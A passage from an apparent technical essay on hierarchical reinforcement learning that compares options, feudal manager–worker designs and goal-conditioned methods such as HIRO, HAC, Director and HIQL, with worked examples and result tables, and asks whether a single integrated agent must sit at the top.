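| Forced to choose again at every step | 963.2 | 822.3 | 384.4 | 122.5 |
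| Same, with 10% random actions during training | 36.5 | 45.2 | 55.1 | 85.0 |

Forcing a new choice at every step made almost no difference, so the improvement from extra options can't have come from longer behaviours. The last row shows that the problem was too little exploration by the options' internal policies in the original settings. The program multiplies each estimated advantage by 250 before it reaches the policy, so an advantage of 0.032 is enough to push an action's probability from 25% to over 99.9%. The program then almost never tries another action in that state, which Liu and Jing call "policy necrosis". With some random actions during training, a single option solved the task, and adding more made the results worse.

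Extra options helped because where one was stuck on a wrong action, another often wasn't. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck in about 59% of states, however many options there were, but the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Even with eight options, the top level picked a stuck one in 43% of states when a working one was available.

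Liu and Jing's conclusion that learned termination is not a source of performance seems slightly too strong, and "unreliable" would be fairer. In the original version of the task, where the only reward is for reaching the goal, learned termination shortened runs by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and lengthened runs by 11% to 37% with eight. Liu and Jing also call the switching charge and the approach of *The Termination Critic* stopgaps, which hold off the drift towards constant switching without removing its cause, but they leave open whether either can be shown to help.

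Their grid has only 104 cells, so a flat policy can learn it easily and longer behaviours can add little. They found the same benefit from exploration with neural networks, but the effect of learned termination there had no consistent direction. The results give good reason to doubt the standard demonstration of the option-critic, but much less reason to doubt that options help on long tasks.

### Finding options automatically

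According to the 2025 overview by Klissarov and colleagues, it is still unclear what makes a set of options good. Finding a good set is also a hard search problem, because a program has to choose the starting states, policy and stopping condition of every option together. They describe three common ways to narrow the search. A designer can give each option its own objective, fix when options may start or stop, or have options share parameters so that what the program learns about one carries over to similar ones.

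Wayfarer, a more recent program described in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), gives each option its own objective. It learns features of the game screen that change slowly as the program moves around. In an office building, such a feature might be low at one end and high at the other. For each feature, Wayfarer learns one option to raise it and another to lower it. Options end with a fixed probability at every step, so termination is not learned and cannot collapse. The top level is a separate network that estimates the value of each basic action and option and picks the one with the highest value.

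Lintunen and Machado tested it on ten Atari games known to be hard for reinforcement learning. It scored higher overall than two strong flat programs that also learn from one copy of the game at a time, and about as high as DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plays several copies in parallel. In a shorter comparison, its median score was 2.5 times that of a version without options, but its mean score was only 1.2 times as high. In *Private Eye*, one option learned to travel to the gun, a key item, a trip that takes about 600 correct decisions with basic actions. No program scored above zero in *Pitfall!*.

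The top level doesn't always keep using the options. In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer strongly preferred options just after it discovered a new room, then shifted towards basic actions as the room became familiar. Lintunen and Machado suggest that it uses options to reach new places and then distils what it learned there into a policy over basic actions. If so, the hierarchy is partly a temporary aid that the program needs less as it learns.

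### What sits at the top, and who put it there

The top level in all these programs picks the option with the highest estimated value, apart from some random exploration. It could be even simpler, since Klissarov and colleagues note that the policy over options can be a hand-written program with fixed rules.

A defender of the integrated agent could reply that we should look for it in how the values are computed rather than in how they are compared. Wayfarer supports this to some extent. Its options are built on features that the program can control, while its top network can also use features that the program can't control, such as a countdown timer or passing traffic. The top network also learns from the whole game score, so it holds more of the system's information and aims than any single option does. Together with its learning rule, it would count as an agent on Kenton and colleagues'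 definition, since its choices would change if actions started to have different effects.

It is less clear that the program needs this network to choose the options. Lintunen and Machado also tried a version in which the main network learns values only for basic actions, and options are picked at random and only during exploration. This version did about as well in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall. Part of that gap came from a difference in how the two versions explored. When both explored in the same way, learning which option to pick seemed to help only slightly. The main network still chose most actions in both versions, so this is evidence only about the choice of options, not about the whole top level.

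Another objection is that these methods still depend on people's choices. Sutton and colleagues decided that hallways mattered, Bacon and colleagues set the number of options and the 0.01 margin, and Lintunen and Machado chose what kind of feature an option should follow. They also observe that when successful deep-learning systems act on several time scales, their designers have usually engineered those scales.

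The objection is strong against the four-rooms experiment, whose simple top level worked partly because its designers already knew the floor plan. It is weaker against the option-critic and Wayfarer, whose designers didn't tell them where to go. But none of these programs chose its own reward. If that is enough to show that an agent must sit at the top, it shows the same for a flat policy, which needs a reward just as much. The objection is then about where rewards come from rather than layers in particular.

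## Feudal systems: managers that set tasks and reward obedience

In a feudal system, the manager sets the worker's task and reward, whereas in the option-critic both levels learn from the environment's reward. The feudal worker learns to do whatever earns the manager's reward. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) modelled the design on a feudal fiefdom, which they saw as one extreme among forms of control. Each manager has absolute power over the managers below it but must satisfy the one above it or be punished itself.

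### A maze divided into quarters

Dayan and Hinton's program has to find a goal in a maze. They divide the maze into quarters, each quarter into four smaller squares, and so on down to single cells. An 8 by 8 maze has four levels, with the whole maze at level 0, 4 quarters at level 1, 16 squares at level 2 and 64 cells at level 3. Every area larger than a cell has its own manager.

The five commands are N, S, E and W, which mean "move to the next area in that direction", and *, which means "search for the goal inside this area". A cell has nothing inside it to search, so only the four moves are available at the lowest level.

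Suppose the program is in the north-west quarter and the command for that quarter is S. One step then goes as follows:

1. The quarter's manager checks which of its four squares the program is in and compares its Q-values for the possible commands. Because the command from above is S, these values estimate the length of the path to the south-west quarter.
2. The manager picks a command, with better values more likely to win, and sends it one level down.
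3. The manager of the current square does the same with its four cells, so its choice is a move from one cell to the next.
4. The program makes the move. If this takes it into a new area at some level, it updates the values for that level too, but only if all the lower levels did as they were told.

The values have the form Q(x, g, a), where x is the program's location at the next finer level, g is the command from above and a is the command to send down. Whether a is good depends on g. Heading east makes sense if the quarter's command is E but is usually a detour if the command is S.

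Each manager's table is small, with 100 entries for 4 locations, 5 commands from above and 5 to send down. But a 32 by 32 maze needs so many managers that the feudal program has about 29,000 entries to learn in total. Ordinary Q-learning has 4,096, one for each of 4 moves in 1,024 cells.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

Dayan and Hinton's first principle is reward hiding. A manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not this helped with the manager's own task. If the command was to go south and the program reached the southern quarter, the lower manager gets its reward even if the goal was in the north. It gets no reward if the program went a different way, even if that led to the goal. The lower levels can therefore become good at moving around the maze before the program has ever found the goal.

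*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains why a rule like this is useful. A program with a manager and a worker must work out which step led to a reward, and also whether a bad result came from a poor goal or poor execution. Under reward hiding, only execution affects the worker's reward. The condition in step 4 keeps a worker's failed attempt from counting against the manager's good command.

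The second principle is information hiding. A manager receives the program's location only in the detail its own choices require. It has no information about the command its own manager received, or about how the levels below carried out its commands. It needs only a signal of whether they succeeded and at what cost.

The lower levels can learn to follow commands that have no built-in meaning. The command S is at first an arbitrary label, and it comes to mean "go south" only because going south earns the reward. Dayan and Hinton describe the result as a rat's mind composed of "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who trained animals with rewards.

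### Slower at first, faster later

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal program with ordinary Q-learning in a 32 by 32 maze, measuring the average number of steps to the goal from all possible test locations. The feudal program was slower at first because it wasted many moves that didn't carry out any higher command, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong areas. After that it learned much faster than Q-learning, because it could decide that the goal was in another part of the maze and go straight there.

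The pattern was similar when the goal was moved. The feudal program took a while to stop searching in the old place, but then explored efficiently because its lower levels could already get around the maze. Ordinary Q-learning had learned only how to reach the old goal. Tests on other mazes suggested that the feudal program overtakes Q-learning sooner when the task is more complex.

At first, the levels learned from the bottom up. The higher levels later learned good commands too, which was easier for them because they had few locations to consider.

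Dayan and Hinton attach several caveats:

- They made little effort to tune either program, so the comparison calls for some care.
- The design needs a sensible way to divide the problem. It would not perform well if the areas at the higher levels were not connected regions.
- Every manager has to learn to carry out every command it might receive, including useless ones. This is wasteful for a single fixed task, so the design suits tasks that change.
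- Dividing the maze can make routes worse. In one cell, the trained program goes north although south would be better.
- A manager that receives only a coarse location may not have enough information to predict what will happen next. Dayan and Hinton consider this the more serious concern, since it can make a problem impossible to solve.

Their experiment also leaves open whether several levels can reliably learn at once. As the lower levels improve, the same command produces different results, so each manager faces a changing environment. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) summarises a proof by Carvalho, Melo and Santos that Q-learning nevertheless converges to the correct solution at every level, with probability 1. They show that each level's environment changes smoothly with the policy below it, and that Q-learning converges in an environment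 that changes but eventually settles down. The proof doesn't show that Q-learning converges quickly.

### A top level with only one action

At level 0, the only action is *, which amounts to "find the goal somewhere in this maze". There is therefore no choice to make at the top level, and replacing it with a fixed symbol would not change the program's behavior.

The first real choice is which quarter to head for. Dayan and Hinton are slightly unclear about which manager makes it, because in one of their examples the level 0 manager issues the command S. If that manager chooses between quarters, * is a standing order it follows rather than a decision it makes. Either way, the command at the top of the chain is constant.

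The highest decision in the program also uses very little information. Specifying one of 1,024 cells takes 10 bits, but choosing which quarter to head for uses only the 2 bits that identify the current quarter. To make that choice, the program compares at most five values from a table of 20.

So this hierarchy works without an integrated agent at the top, although the maze makes that easy because its goal never changes and can be written as a constant. A robot that fetched a different parcel each day would need some way of selecting the parcel. Dayan and Hinton chose the maze's goal themselves when they wrote the program, so tracing the goals back to their source leads outside the program to its designers.

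### Goals as directions

The maze's areas and commands were defined in advance. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) let the manager learn its own commands. Their program, FuN, plays video games from the images on the screen. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers, which the manager and the worker both receive. The manager converts this list into a state s in a space that it learns, and outputs a goal g, a direction in that space.

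A direction is an easier goal than a destination because the worker can usually shift the state a little in a given direction but may be unable to reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, one learned goal made the submarine rise for air.

The worker receives the sum of the latest goals, so its instructions change gradually. It converts this sum into 16 numbers and uses them to weigh the available actions. The conversion has no constant term, so the worker can't learn to ignore the manager by replacing the goals with a fixed signal.

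FuN measures obedience by the cosine between the direction of the goal and the direction in which the state actually moved:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The worker's intrinsic reward at time t is the average over the last c steps, with c = 10 in the experiments:

r = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i = 1 to c

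The manager adjusts its goal according to how well the game went afterwards. If R is the return and V is the manager's estimate of the return beforehand, then A = R − V is called the advantage. The update is

change in g ∝ A · ∂cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g)/∂g

Suppose the goal was (1, 0) and the state moved by (3, 4), a distance of 5. The cosine is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0)/5 = 0.6, so this goal contributes 0.6 to the worker's average. A movement of (30, 40) would give the same result, since the cosine depends only on direction.

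For the manager, the derivative of the cosine at this goal is (0, 0.8). If the manager expected a return of 3 and got 5, the advantage is +2. With a step size of 0.1, the goal becomes (1, 0.16), and its cosine with the actual movement rises from 0.60 to 0.72. If the return was only 1, the advantage is −2. The goal becomes (1, −0.16), and the cosine falls to 0.47. The goal thus turns towards movements that went better than expected and away from those that went worse. (In practice the update changes the manager's network rather than the goal itself, so the goal turns only roughly like this.)

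If the score went up, this update turns the goal towards the direction the worker moved, even if the worker disobeyed. Dayan and Hinton's managers, by contrast, learn only from commands that the lower levels carried out. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify the update by assuming that the probability of moving in a given direction is proportional to e raised to the power of its cosine with the goal. A movement straight along the goal is then about 7.4 times as likely as one in the opposite direction. The logarithm of this probability is the cosine plus a constant, so the ordinary policy gradient for choosing where to end up reduces to their update. The assumption becomes more accurate as the worker learns to obey.

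No gradients pass between the worker and the manager. Engineers usually train a network as a whole, which here would mean adjusting the manager's goals in whatever way made the worker's actions score better. Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided this because the goals would then be numbers inside one large network, with no particular meaning.

### Scores and ablations

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to avoid deadly traps and gets few rewards. FuN solved the first room within 200 million steps of training and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat program with a recurrent network of about the same size took more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for completing the first room, and stayed at that score until about 900 million steps. FuN's goals in the first room corresponded to useful stages such as the ladder and the key, which the designers of an earlier program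 had to specify themselves.

These curves average the best 5 of 100 runs with different settings, so they show each program's potential rather than its typical performance. The flat program did best in *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*, and there was little difference in two other games. *Montezuma's Revenge* doesn't require a manager, since Vezhnevets and colleagues credit another group with major progress on it using extra rewards for exploring new places.

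Vezhnevets and colleagues then changed parts of FuN in separate tests, a procedure called ablation. Performance was much worse when the worker's gradients trained the goals and there was no intrinsic reward. This supports the separation between levels, but the test changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the gradients alone. Performance was also much worse when the manager learned the goal as an ordinary action, or when it set destinations instead of directions.

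They also tried a purely feudal version, in which the worker gets only the intrinsic reward. It did better than those three alternatives but worse than the full program, whose worker also receives the environment's reward.

### Should the worker see the environment's reward?

FuN's worker maximises R + αR′, where R is the return from the environment, R′ is the return from obedience and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and following the goal earns 0.8 for obedience and nothing from the game, while a detour earns 0.2 for obedience and 1 point from the game. FuN's worker takes the detour, because 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 is more than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Reward hiding is meant to prevent such detours by rewarding the worker only for obedience, so a purely feudal worker follows the goal, which earns 0.8 rather than 0.2.

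FuN's manager is still the top level, but it is no longer the only source of the worker's aims, and the worker can partly make up for a bad goal. The better design therefore had less strict layers, which is some evidence against the idea that all of a system's aims must be combined at the top.

More recent experiments suggest that this depends on the task. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents to gather resources on a grid. An agent earns a reward by consuming a resource, but it can instead deliver the resource to a fixed location, which lengthens the episode and can lead to a higher return. A manager sends each agent a goal every 5 steps. The table gives the average return for three versions of the worker's reward.

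| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the manager only | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| From the manager and the environment | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| From the environment only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

Letting workers see the environment's reward may have helped slightly on the easy grid, although results varied a lot between runs. On the hard grid, it made performance much worse. The workers probably learned to consume resources immediately, as the flat programs did in the same test. Hiding the reward from workers seems better when quick gains conflict with the longer-term aim. In a second task, where robots explore an area together, hiding the reward from workers made little difference, but hiding it from the middle managers cut the return roughly in half.

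This differs from the original reward hiding because the workers' reward is the manager's advantage, which depends on how the outcome compares with the manager's estimate. A worker that faithfully carries out a bad goal therefore gets a low reward, whereas Dayan and Hinton's scheme would have rewarded it.

The manager in the gathering task is also only partly integrated. It combines the observations of all ten agents, but it evaluates the goal it sets for each agent by that agent's own reward rather than by a shared reward.

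### When managers and workers are separate agents

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) gives the roles of manager and worker to separate agents that act at the same time and see different things. In the paper's first task, a "listener" has to go to one of several coloured landmarks but can't tell which is the target. A "speaker" sees the target's colour and can send messages, but can't see the listener or move.

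The usual approach rewards both agents according to how close the listener is to the target. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker the manager and gave only the speaker this reward. They rewarded the listener according to its distance from whichever landmark the speaker named.

They compared this with two flat methods that use the shared reward. In the independent method, each agent learns from its own observations. In the centralised method, each agent's value function also receives the observations and actions of all the other agents during training. The last column of the table gives the score for going to the middle of the landmarks. Scores closer to zero are better.

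| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | Centralised | Independent | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

The centralised method matched the feudal one on the smallest task and learned it faster, but it scaled badly. Pooling all the agents' information during training was therefore not enough to make it scale, and the feudal speaker succeeded without it. However, the feudal system had a head start because the designers had already specified which message stands for which landmark.

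With one listener, the speaker's job is also very simple. It receives a colour and has to name the landmark of that colour, which a 12-entry lookup table could do perfectly. The speaker is at the top because it has the one piece of information the listener lacks.

In a second, harder task, three listeners have to cover three green landmarks and avoid three blue ones without bumping into each other, and only the speaker can see the colours. The feudal agents covered more than twice as many targets as those trained with the centralised method, and both flat methods had over four times as many collisions as the feudal agents. In a version with one faster listener, tested on layouts with one distant target and two near ones, the speaker always sent the faster listener to the distant target, which requires more than looking up colours in a table.

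Even here, not all of the system's aims come from the speaker. Collisions reduce only the workers' rewards, so the workers learn to avoid them without instruction from the speaker. Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that this makes their reward hiding "not complete."

They also tested the system without some of the training aids. Normally the workers practise for a while before the speaker starts to learn, and during this time the speaker tries the possible goals about equally often. Without this practice, the system did worse but still beat both flat methods.

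A small game illustrates why a manager helps agents coordinate. Two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 point if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If one player is made the manager, it can promise the other a reward for choosing A, then choose B itself. It could also promise a reward for B and choose A. The manager has to go first, but it could toss a coin to decide which promise to make, since both solutions are worth the same.

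### A single node at the top

*Feudal Graph Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Khehra and Cini, 2023) applies the feudal design to the parts of a simulated robot. Each limb has a worker, a middle manager directs a group of limbs such as a leg, and a single node at the top sends goals to the middle managers. The top node learns from the environment's reward. The lower levels receive that reward plus an intrinsic reward for following their goals.

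For a two-legged walking robot, they compared the full system with three altered versions:

- Without the intrinsic reward, the return was lower.
- With two levels instead of three, the return was about as low as without the intrinsic reward.
- With all levels trained together on the environment's reward, the return was lower and learning was slower.

The altered versions were more likely to get stuck in a poor way of moving, such as jumping instead of walking. Marzi, Khehra and Cini ran each version only four times, so the exact differences are uncertain. The benefit of the hierarchy also depended on the robot's body. An ordinary flat network controlled a one-legged hopping robot better than the hierarchy did.

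None of these tests shows that a hierarchy needs a single node at the top, because they remove a level or change the rewards and don't compare one top node with two. Ahilan and Dayan mention that a hierarchy could have several managers at the highest level, but they didn't test such a hierarchy. They rule out only loops, in which managers would set each other's rewards.

In the robot exploration task, Marzi, Alippi and Cini did alter the middle of the hierarchy. Their full system regroups the robots under different middle managers as they move around. With seven robots, it scored 121, compared with 82 with fixed groups and 96 with no middle managers. The middle level therefore helped only when the groups changed as the robots moved. The regrouping follows a fixed rule based on the robots' positions, so the top manager doesn't decide it.

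### How long a goal has to last

In several of these systems, goals were useful mainly when they stayed in force for more than one step. Ahilan and Dayan's speaker normally repeats each message for 8 steps. When it could change the message at every step, the feudal system did no better than the centralised method, but repeating each message just once greatly improved the result. Marzi, Khehra and Cini found the same in a task where nodes of a network sort themselves into groups. When the managers changed their goals at every step, performance fell drastically with groups of 40 but only slightly with groups of 10. FuN was less sensitive, since training its manager to look only one step ahead made it worse, but by less than most of the other changes tested.

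Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, added FuN's directional goals to a network that solves visual puzzles, where the worker's "movements" are changes in the network's internal state rather than actions in a game. The training error was 1.640 without goals, 1.674 with a new goal at every step and 1.544 with a new goal every three steps. The last figure came from a lucky run. The average over five runs was 1.595, so the benefit is modest. The weight on obedience also had to be small. When Chadha doubled the best weight, the benefit almost disappeared, and in a separate test at that weight, learned goals did harm while random ones made almost no difference.

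Keeping a goal in place is the simplest part of a manager's job, since a counter can do it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that in systems such as drones and communication networks, the upper level could instead choose again only when an event occurs, such as the battery running low or a connection becoming congested. A threshold can trigger that choice, but something still has to select the new goal.

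## Goal-conditioned hierarchies: stacking levels that set target states

In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the manager's actions are target states for a single worker network. For the parcel robot, a target could be "at the east door with the gripper open", written as a list of numbers. Several of the systems below use ordinary measurements, such as positions and joint angles, as targets, whereas FuN uses learned directions.

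This design makes it easy to add levels, because a manager that receives one target state and outputs another can sit above a worker or below another manager. The main difficulty is that the manager has to learn what its targets achieve while the worker is still learning to reach them.

### One worker for every target

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level program called HIRO and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". Every c steps, HIRO's manager outputs a desired change g in the robot's measurements. If the robot is in state s, the target is s + g. After each step, the worker's reward is minus the distance still to go:

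r = −‖s + g − s′‖

The program also replaces g with s + g − s′, which keeps the target in the same place. For example, if the robot is at 2 metres and g is 5, the target is at 7 metres. When the robot moves to 3 metres, the reward is −4 and g becomes 4. The manager learns from the environment's reward over the c steps.

The tasks included walking through a U-shaped maze (Ant Maze), pushing a block out of the way without jamming the route (Ant Push) and pushing a block into a gap to make a bridge (Ant Fall). HIRO's best policies reached the goal in 99%, 92% and 66% of attempts, respectively, while a program with one level made almost no progress.

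Using raw measurements as targets seems to have helped a lot. The worker can immediately start learning to reach positions, even if the manager's choices make no sense yet. When Nachum and colleagues switched HIRO to targets in a learned space, as in FuN, success fell to zero in all three tasks. They had to rebuild FuN's components because its official code wasn't available, so this is not a direct test of FuN.

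### Why old experience misleads the manager

Suppose the robot is at the start of a corridor, and the manager sets a target 8 metres ahead with two steps to get there. The untrained worker moves 2 metres, then 1, and ends at 3. The program stores this as "target 8, ended at 3". After more training, the worker covers half the remaining distance at each step, so with the same target it moves 4 metres, then 2, and ends at 6. The stored record no longer matches the result of setting target 8.

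Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. A manager can avoid stale records by learning only from recent experience, as FuN's does, but this usually takes many more steps of practice. HIRO keeps the old records and changes the targets in them. It looks for the target that would make the current worker take the actions the old worker took. Each candidate gets the score

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

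Here aᵢ is a recorded action, sᵢ is the state in which the old worker took it, gᵢ is the change still needed to reach the candidate target, and μ is the current worker's policy. A score of 0 means a perfect match. In the corridor, the recorded actions were 2 and 1, and the recorded positions were 0 and 2.

| Candidate target | Current worker's actions from 0 and 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the original) | 4 and 3 | −4 |
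| 3 (where the robot ended) | 1.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 0 |

HIRO therefore changes the record to "target 4, ended at 3", which is correct for the current worker. In practice it compares ten candidates: the original target, the place where the robot ended up, and eight random targets near that place.

Nachum and colleagues found that ignoring the problem worked quite well on the easier tasks, but that the correction helped significantly in Ant Push and Ant Fall. They also tried training the worker first and then freezing it. This worked better than the correction in a simple apple-gathering task, which suggests that the correction is imperfect. It worked worse in the harder navigation tasks, probably because the worker needs different skills at different stages.

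If the worker never learns, the manager doesn't face a changing problem. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a hand-designed controller as the worker and proves that the manager's problem then stays the same throughout training. The frozen-worker result suggests that this approach is worthwhile only if the designer can specify a capable worker in advance.

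*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) identifies another weakness of HIRO's correction. Once "target 8" has been changed to "target 4" in the record, the program learns about target 4 but not about target 8, which the manager chose and might choose again. The paper's method keeps the original target and estimates its value under the current worker.

### Training each level as if the one below were perfect

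Hierarchical Actor-Critic, or HAC, deals with the changing worker in a different way. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, train every manager as if the levels below it had already learned their jobs. Their example is a robot on its way to a yellow flag. The manager sets a target, and the worker has at most H = 5 steps to reach it. The worker misses and ends in state s₁. HAC can learn from this in three ways:

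- A **hindsight action** replaces the manager's target with the state the robot reached. The record becomes "target s₁, ended at s₁, reward −1", which is what a perfect worker would have produced if the manager had chosen s₁.
- A **hindsight goal** replaces the goal that a level was pursuing. If the robot ends the episode in s₅, the program can pretend that s₅ was the flag. The final decision then counts as a success, with a reward of 0 instead of −1. Every level gets such records, so each one has some successes to learn from even if it never reaches its real goal.
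- A **subgoal test** checks whether the worker can reach the target now. In a random share of cases, the worker has to follow its current policy without exploratory moves. If it misses, the manager gets a reward of −H, here −5.

The tests are necessary because hindsight actions only cover places that the worker has reached. Without the tests, the program would have no information about more distant targets, and the manager could keep choosing impossible ones because it overestimated their value. If a target is too far away for any worker to reach in 5 steps, the only records for it are failed tests, so its estimated value moves towards −5.

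If a perfect worker could reach a target but the current one can't, the target's estimated value is a weighted average of the values from hindsight records and failed tests. If hindsight records give a value of −3, failed tests give −5, and a fifth of all records are failed tests, the estimate is about 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−5) = −3.4. The target remains a reasonable choice while the worker improves, but the manager will prefer an equally good one that the worker can already reach.

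With this approach, the manager's reward in HAC can't depend on the route the worker takes. The robot reached s₁ by a clumsy worker's route, and nobody knows which route a perfect worker would have taken. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping* concludes that HAC's method is not a general solution to the changing-worker problem. For instance, it wouldn't suit a manager that had to account for the energy used along the way. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the method as a remedy for static environments.

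It is unclear whether HAC's correction is better than HIRO's. With two levels, HAC did significantly better than HIRO on a pendulum, a robot arm and an ant, but HIRO had no hindsight goals, so the two methods differed in more than the correction. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that both styles of relabelling sped up learning in a U-shaped ant maze, but HIRO's worked better.

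### Turning the top level into a middle level

HAC can have any number of levels. In the three-level ant, level 2 receives the task's goal and sets a target for level 1. Level 1 then sets a nearer target for level 0, which controls the joints. If each level gets at most 5 attempts, the three levels can cover 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 basic steps, although no level has to plan more than 5 decisions ahead.

Levy and colleagues compared one, two and three levels in grid worlds and on four simulated control tasks, which were a pendulum task, an arm task and two ant tasks. Two levels did better than one in every task, and three did better than two. The one-level programs also used hindsight goals, so hindsight goals can't explain the difference. The comparison stopped at three levels, so it doesn't show whether adding more would bring further gains.

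Level 1 gets its goal from the task when it is the top of the two-level system, and from level 2 in the three-level system. In both, it receives a state and a goal and outputs a target state, so nothing about its job requires it to be at the top. The three-level system performed better than the two-level one.

However, Levy and colleagues trained each system from scratch instead of adding a new manager to a trained two-level system, so the level 1 networks in the two systems had learned different things. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing an added manager. Its program learns policies that raise or lower particular quantities in the environment, with higher-level policies calling lower-level ones. An added top-level policy can then choose any subgoal the program has learned or is still learning.

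Every HAC level receives the same full state, so level 2 has no extra information about the environment. It does have the final goal, which level 1 now lacks, and its view may be broader in time scale. A defender of the integrated agent could argue that three levels worked better because of that broader view, but not because level 2 has more information about the environment.

### Learning from imagined experience

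HIRO's ant depends on exact coordinates for itself and its goal. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, a program that works from camera images and, for the ant, sensor readings from the robot's own body. Director learns a world model that compresses the robot's observations into 1,024 numbers and predicts how they will change when the robot acts. The manager and worker train on sequences generated by this model.

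The current worker chooses the actions in each imagined sequence, so the manager has no outdated records to correct. The world model does learn from old experience, but this causes less trouble because it learns the effects of basic actions. An action such as rolling forward has the same effect in a given state however good the worker is.

The manager makes eight choices with eight options each, which gives about 16.8 million combinations, and another network converts these choices into a target state. Choosing all 1,024 numbers of the target directly would be hard. The manager chooses again every 8 steps, but the target can be much more than 8 steps away.

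The worker's only reward is for matching the target. If g is the target, s′ is the new state and m is the length of the longer of the two, the reward is

r = (g · s′) / m²

For g = (3, 4) and s′ = (6, 8), Director's reward is 50/100 = 0.5. FuN's cosine would be 1 because the two vectors point the same way, but Director's worker also has to match the goal's magnitude.

The manager learns from the task's reward and from a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which has a tenth of the weight. Without the bonus, the manager might keep sending the worker to states it can already reach.

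Hafner and colleagues tested Director in four ant mazes that gave a reward only for touching the goal. Director learned to solve all four, while DreamerV2, a flat program that also uses a world model, solved only the smallest. In another test, which required stepping on coloured pads in the right order, Director succeeded with up to six pads. Plan2Explore, a flat program with its own exploration bonus, struggled with five and failed completely with six, so a bonus alone was not enough.

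The separation somewhat reduced performance on ordinary tasks that don't need long-term planning. Director did well on many of them, but it matched DreamerV2 only when the worker could also learn from the task's reward. Hafner and colleagues leave a full explanation of why Director works to future research.

Director's manager is the most integrated top level so far. It receives the whole compressed state, and in the standard version it is the worker's only source of information about the task. But Hafner and colleagues note that the manager has no information that its choices correspond to states, something a person in the same position would take for granted. It learns only which choices tend to lead to reward.

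### Two levels from one value function

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, obtain the manager and the worker from the same value function. Their program learns from fixed recordings instead of by trial and error. Its value function V(s, g) estimates the return for getting from s to g when every step before the goal costs 1. Ignoring discounting, this is minus the number of steps. Training takes place in three stages:

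1. The program learns V from pairs of successive states in the recordings. It doesn't need to know which actions produced them.
2. The manager learns to predict the state k steps later in a recording. Examples that made good progress towards the final goal count for more.
3. The worker learns to predict the recorded action. Examples that made good progress towards the state k steps later count for more.

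If s is the current state, s₁ the next one and sₖ the state k steps later, progress is

manager: V(sₖ, g) − V(s, g)

worker: V(s₁, sₖ) − V(s, sₖ)

Each example's weight is e^(β × progress), where β is a hyperparameter. Suppose the robot is 30 steps from the goal. After k steps, it is 22 steps away in one recording and 33 in another, so progress is +8 and −3. At β = 0.1 the weights are 2.23 and 0.74, so the first recording counts about three times as much in the manager's training.

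The manager is trained without the worker, so changes in the worker's behavior don't affect what the manager learns. Like a HAC manager, it learns as if a lower level could carry out its choices.

Splitting the policy helps because V contains errors. Park and colleagues use the example of a robot on a line, with errors that grow in proportion to the distance from the goal. Suppose the goal is 100 steps to the right, the typical error is 10% and subgoals are 10 steps away. A flat policy compares the two neighbouring positions, whose correct values are −99 and −101. These differ by 2, but the typical error in each is about 10. The manager compares −90 with −110, which differ by 20, and the errors are still about 10. The worker compares −9 with −11, which also differ by 2, but the errors are about 1.

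By Park and colleagues' formulas, the flat policy moves in the wrong direction 44% of the time and the two-level policy at most 16% of the time. The formulas probably exaggerate the two-level policy's advantage because they assume that errors in neighbouring states are independent. A neural network tends to make similar errors in similar states, and these partly cancel when the states are compared. But in a maze presented as images, HIQL's actions were also correct more often than a flat policy's, especially when the goal was far away.

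Noisy value estimates are still a problem for the manager. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them a central bottleneck for methods of this kind. Its method replaces the value-based choice of subgoals with a guided generative model and keeps a separately trained worker.

### One goal-setter or two?

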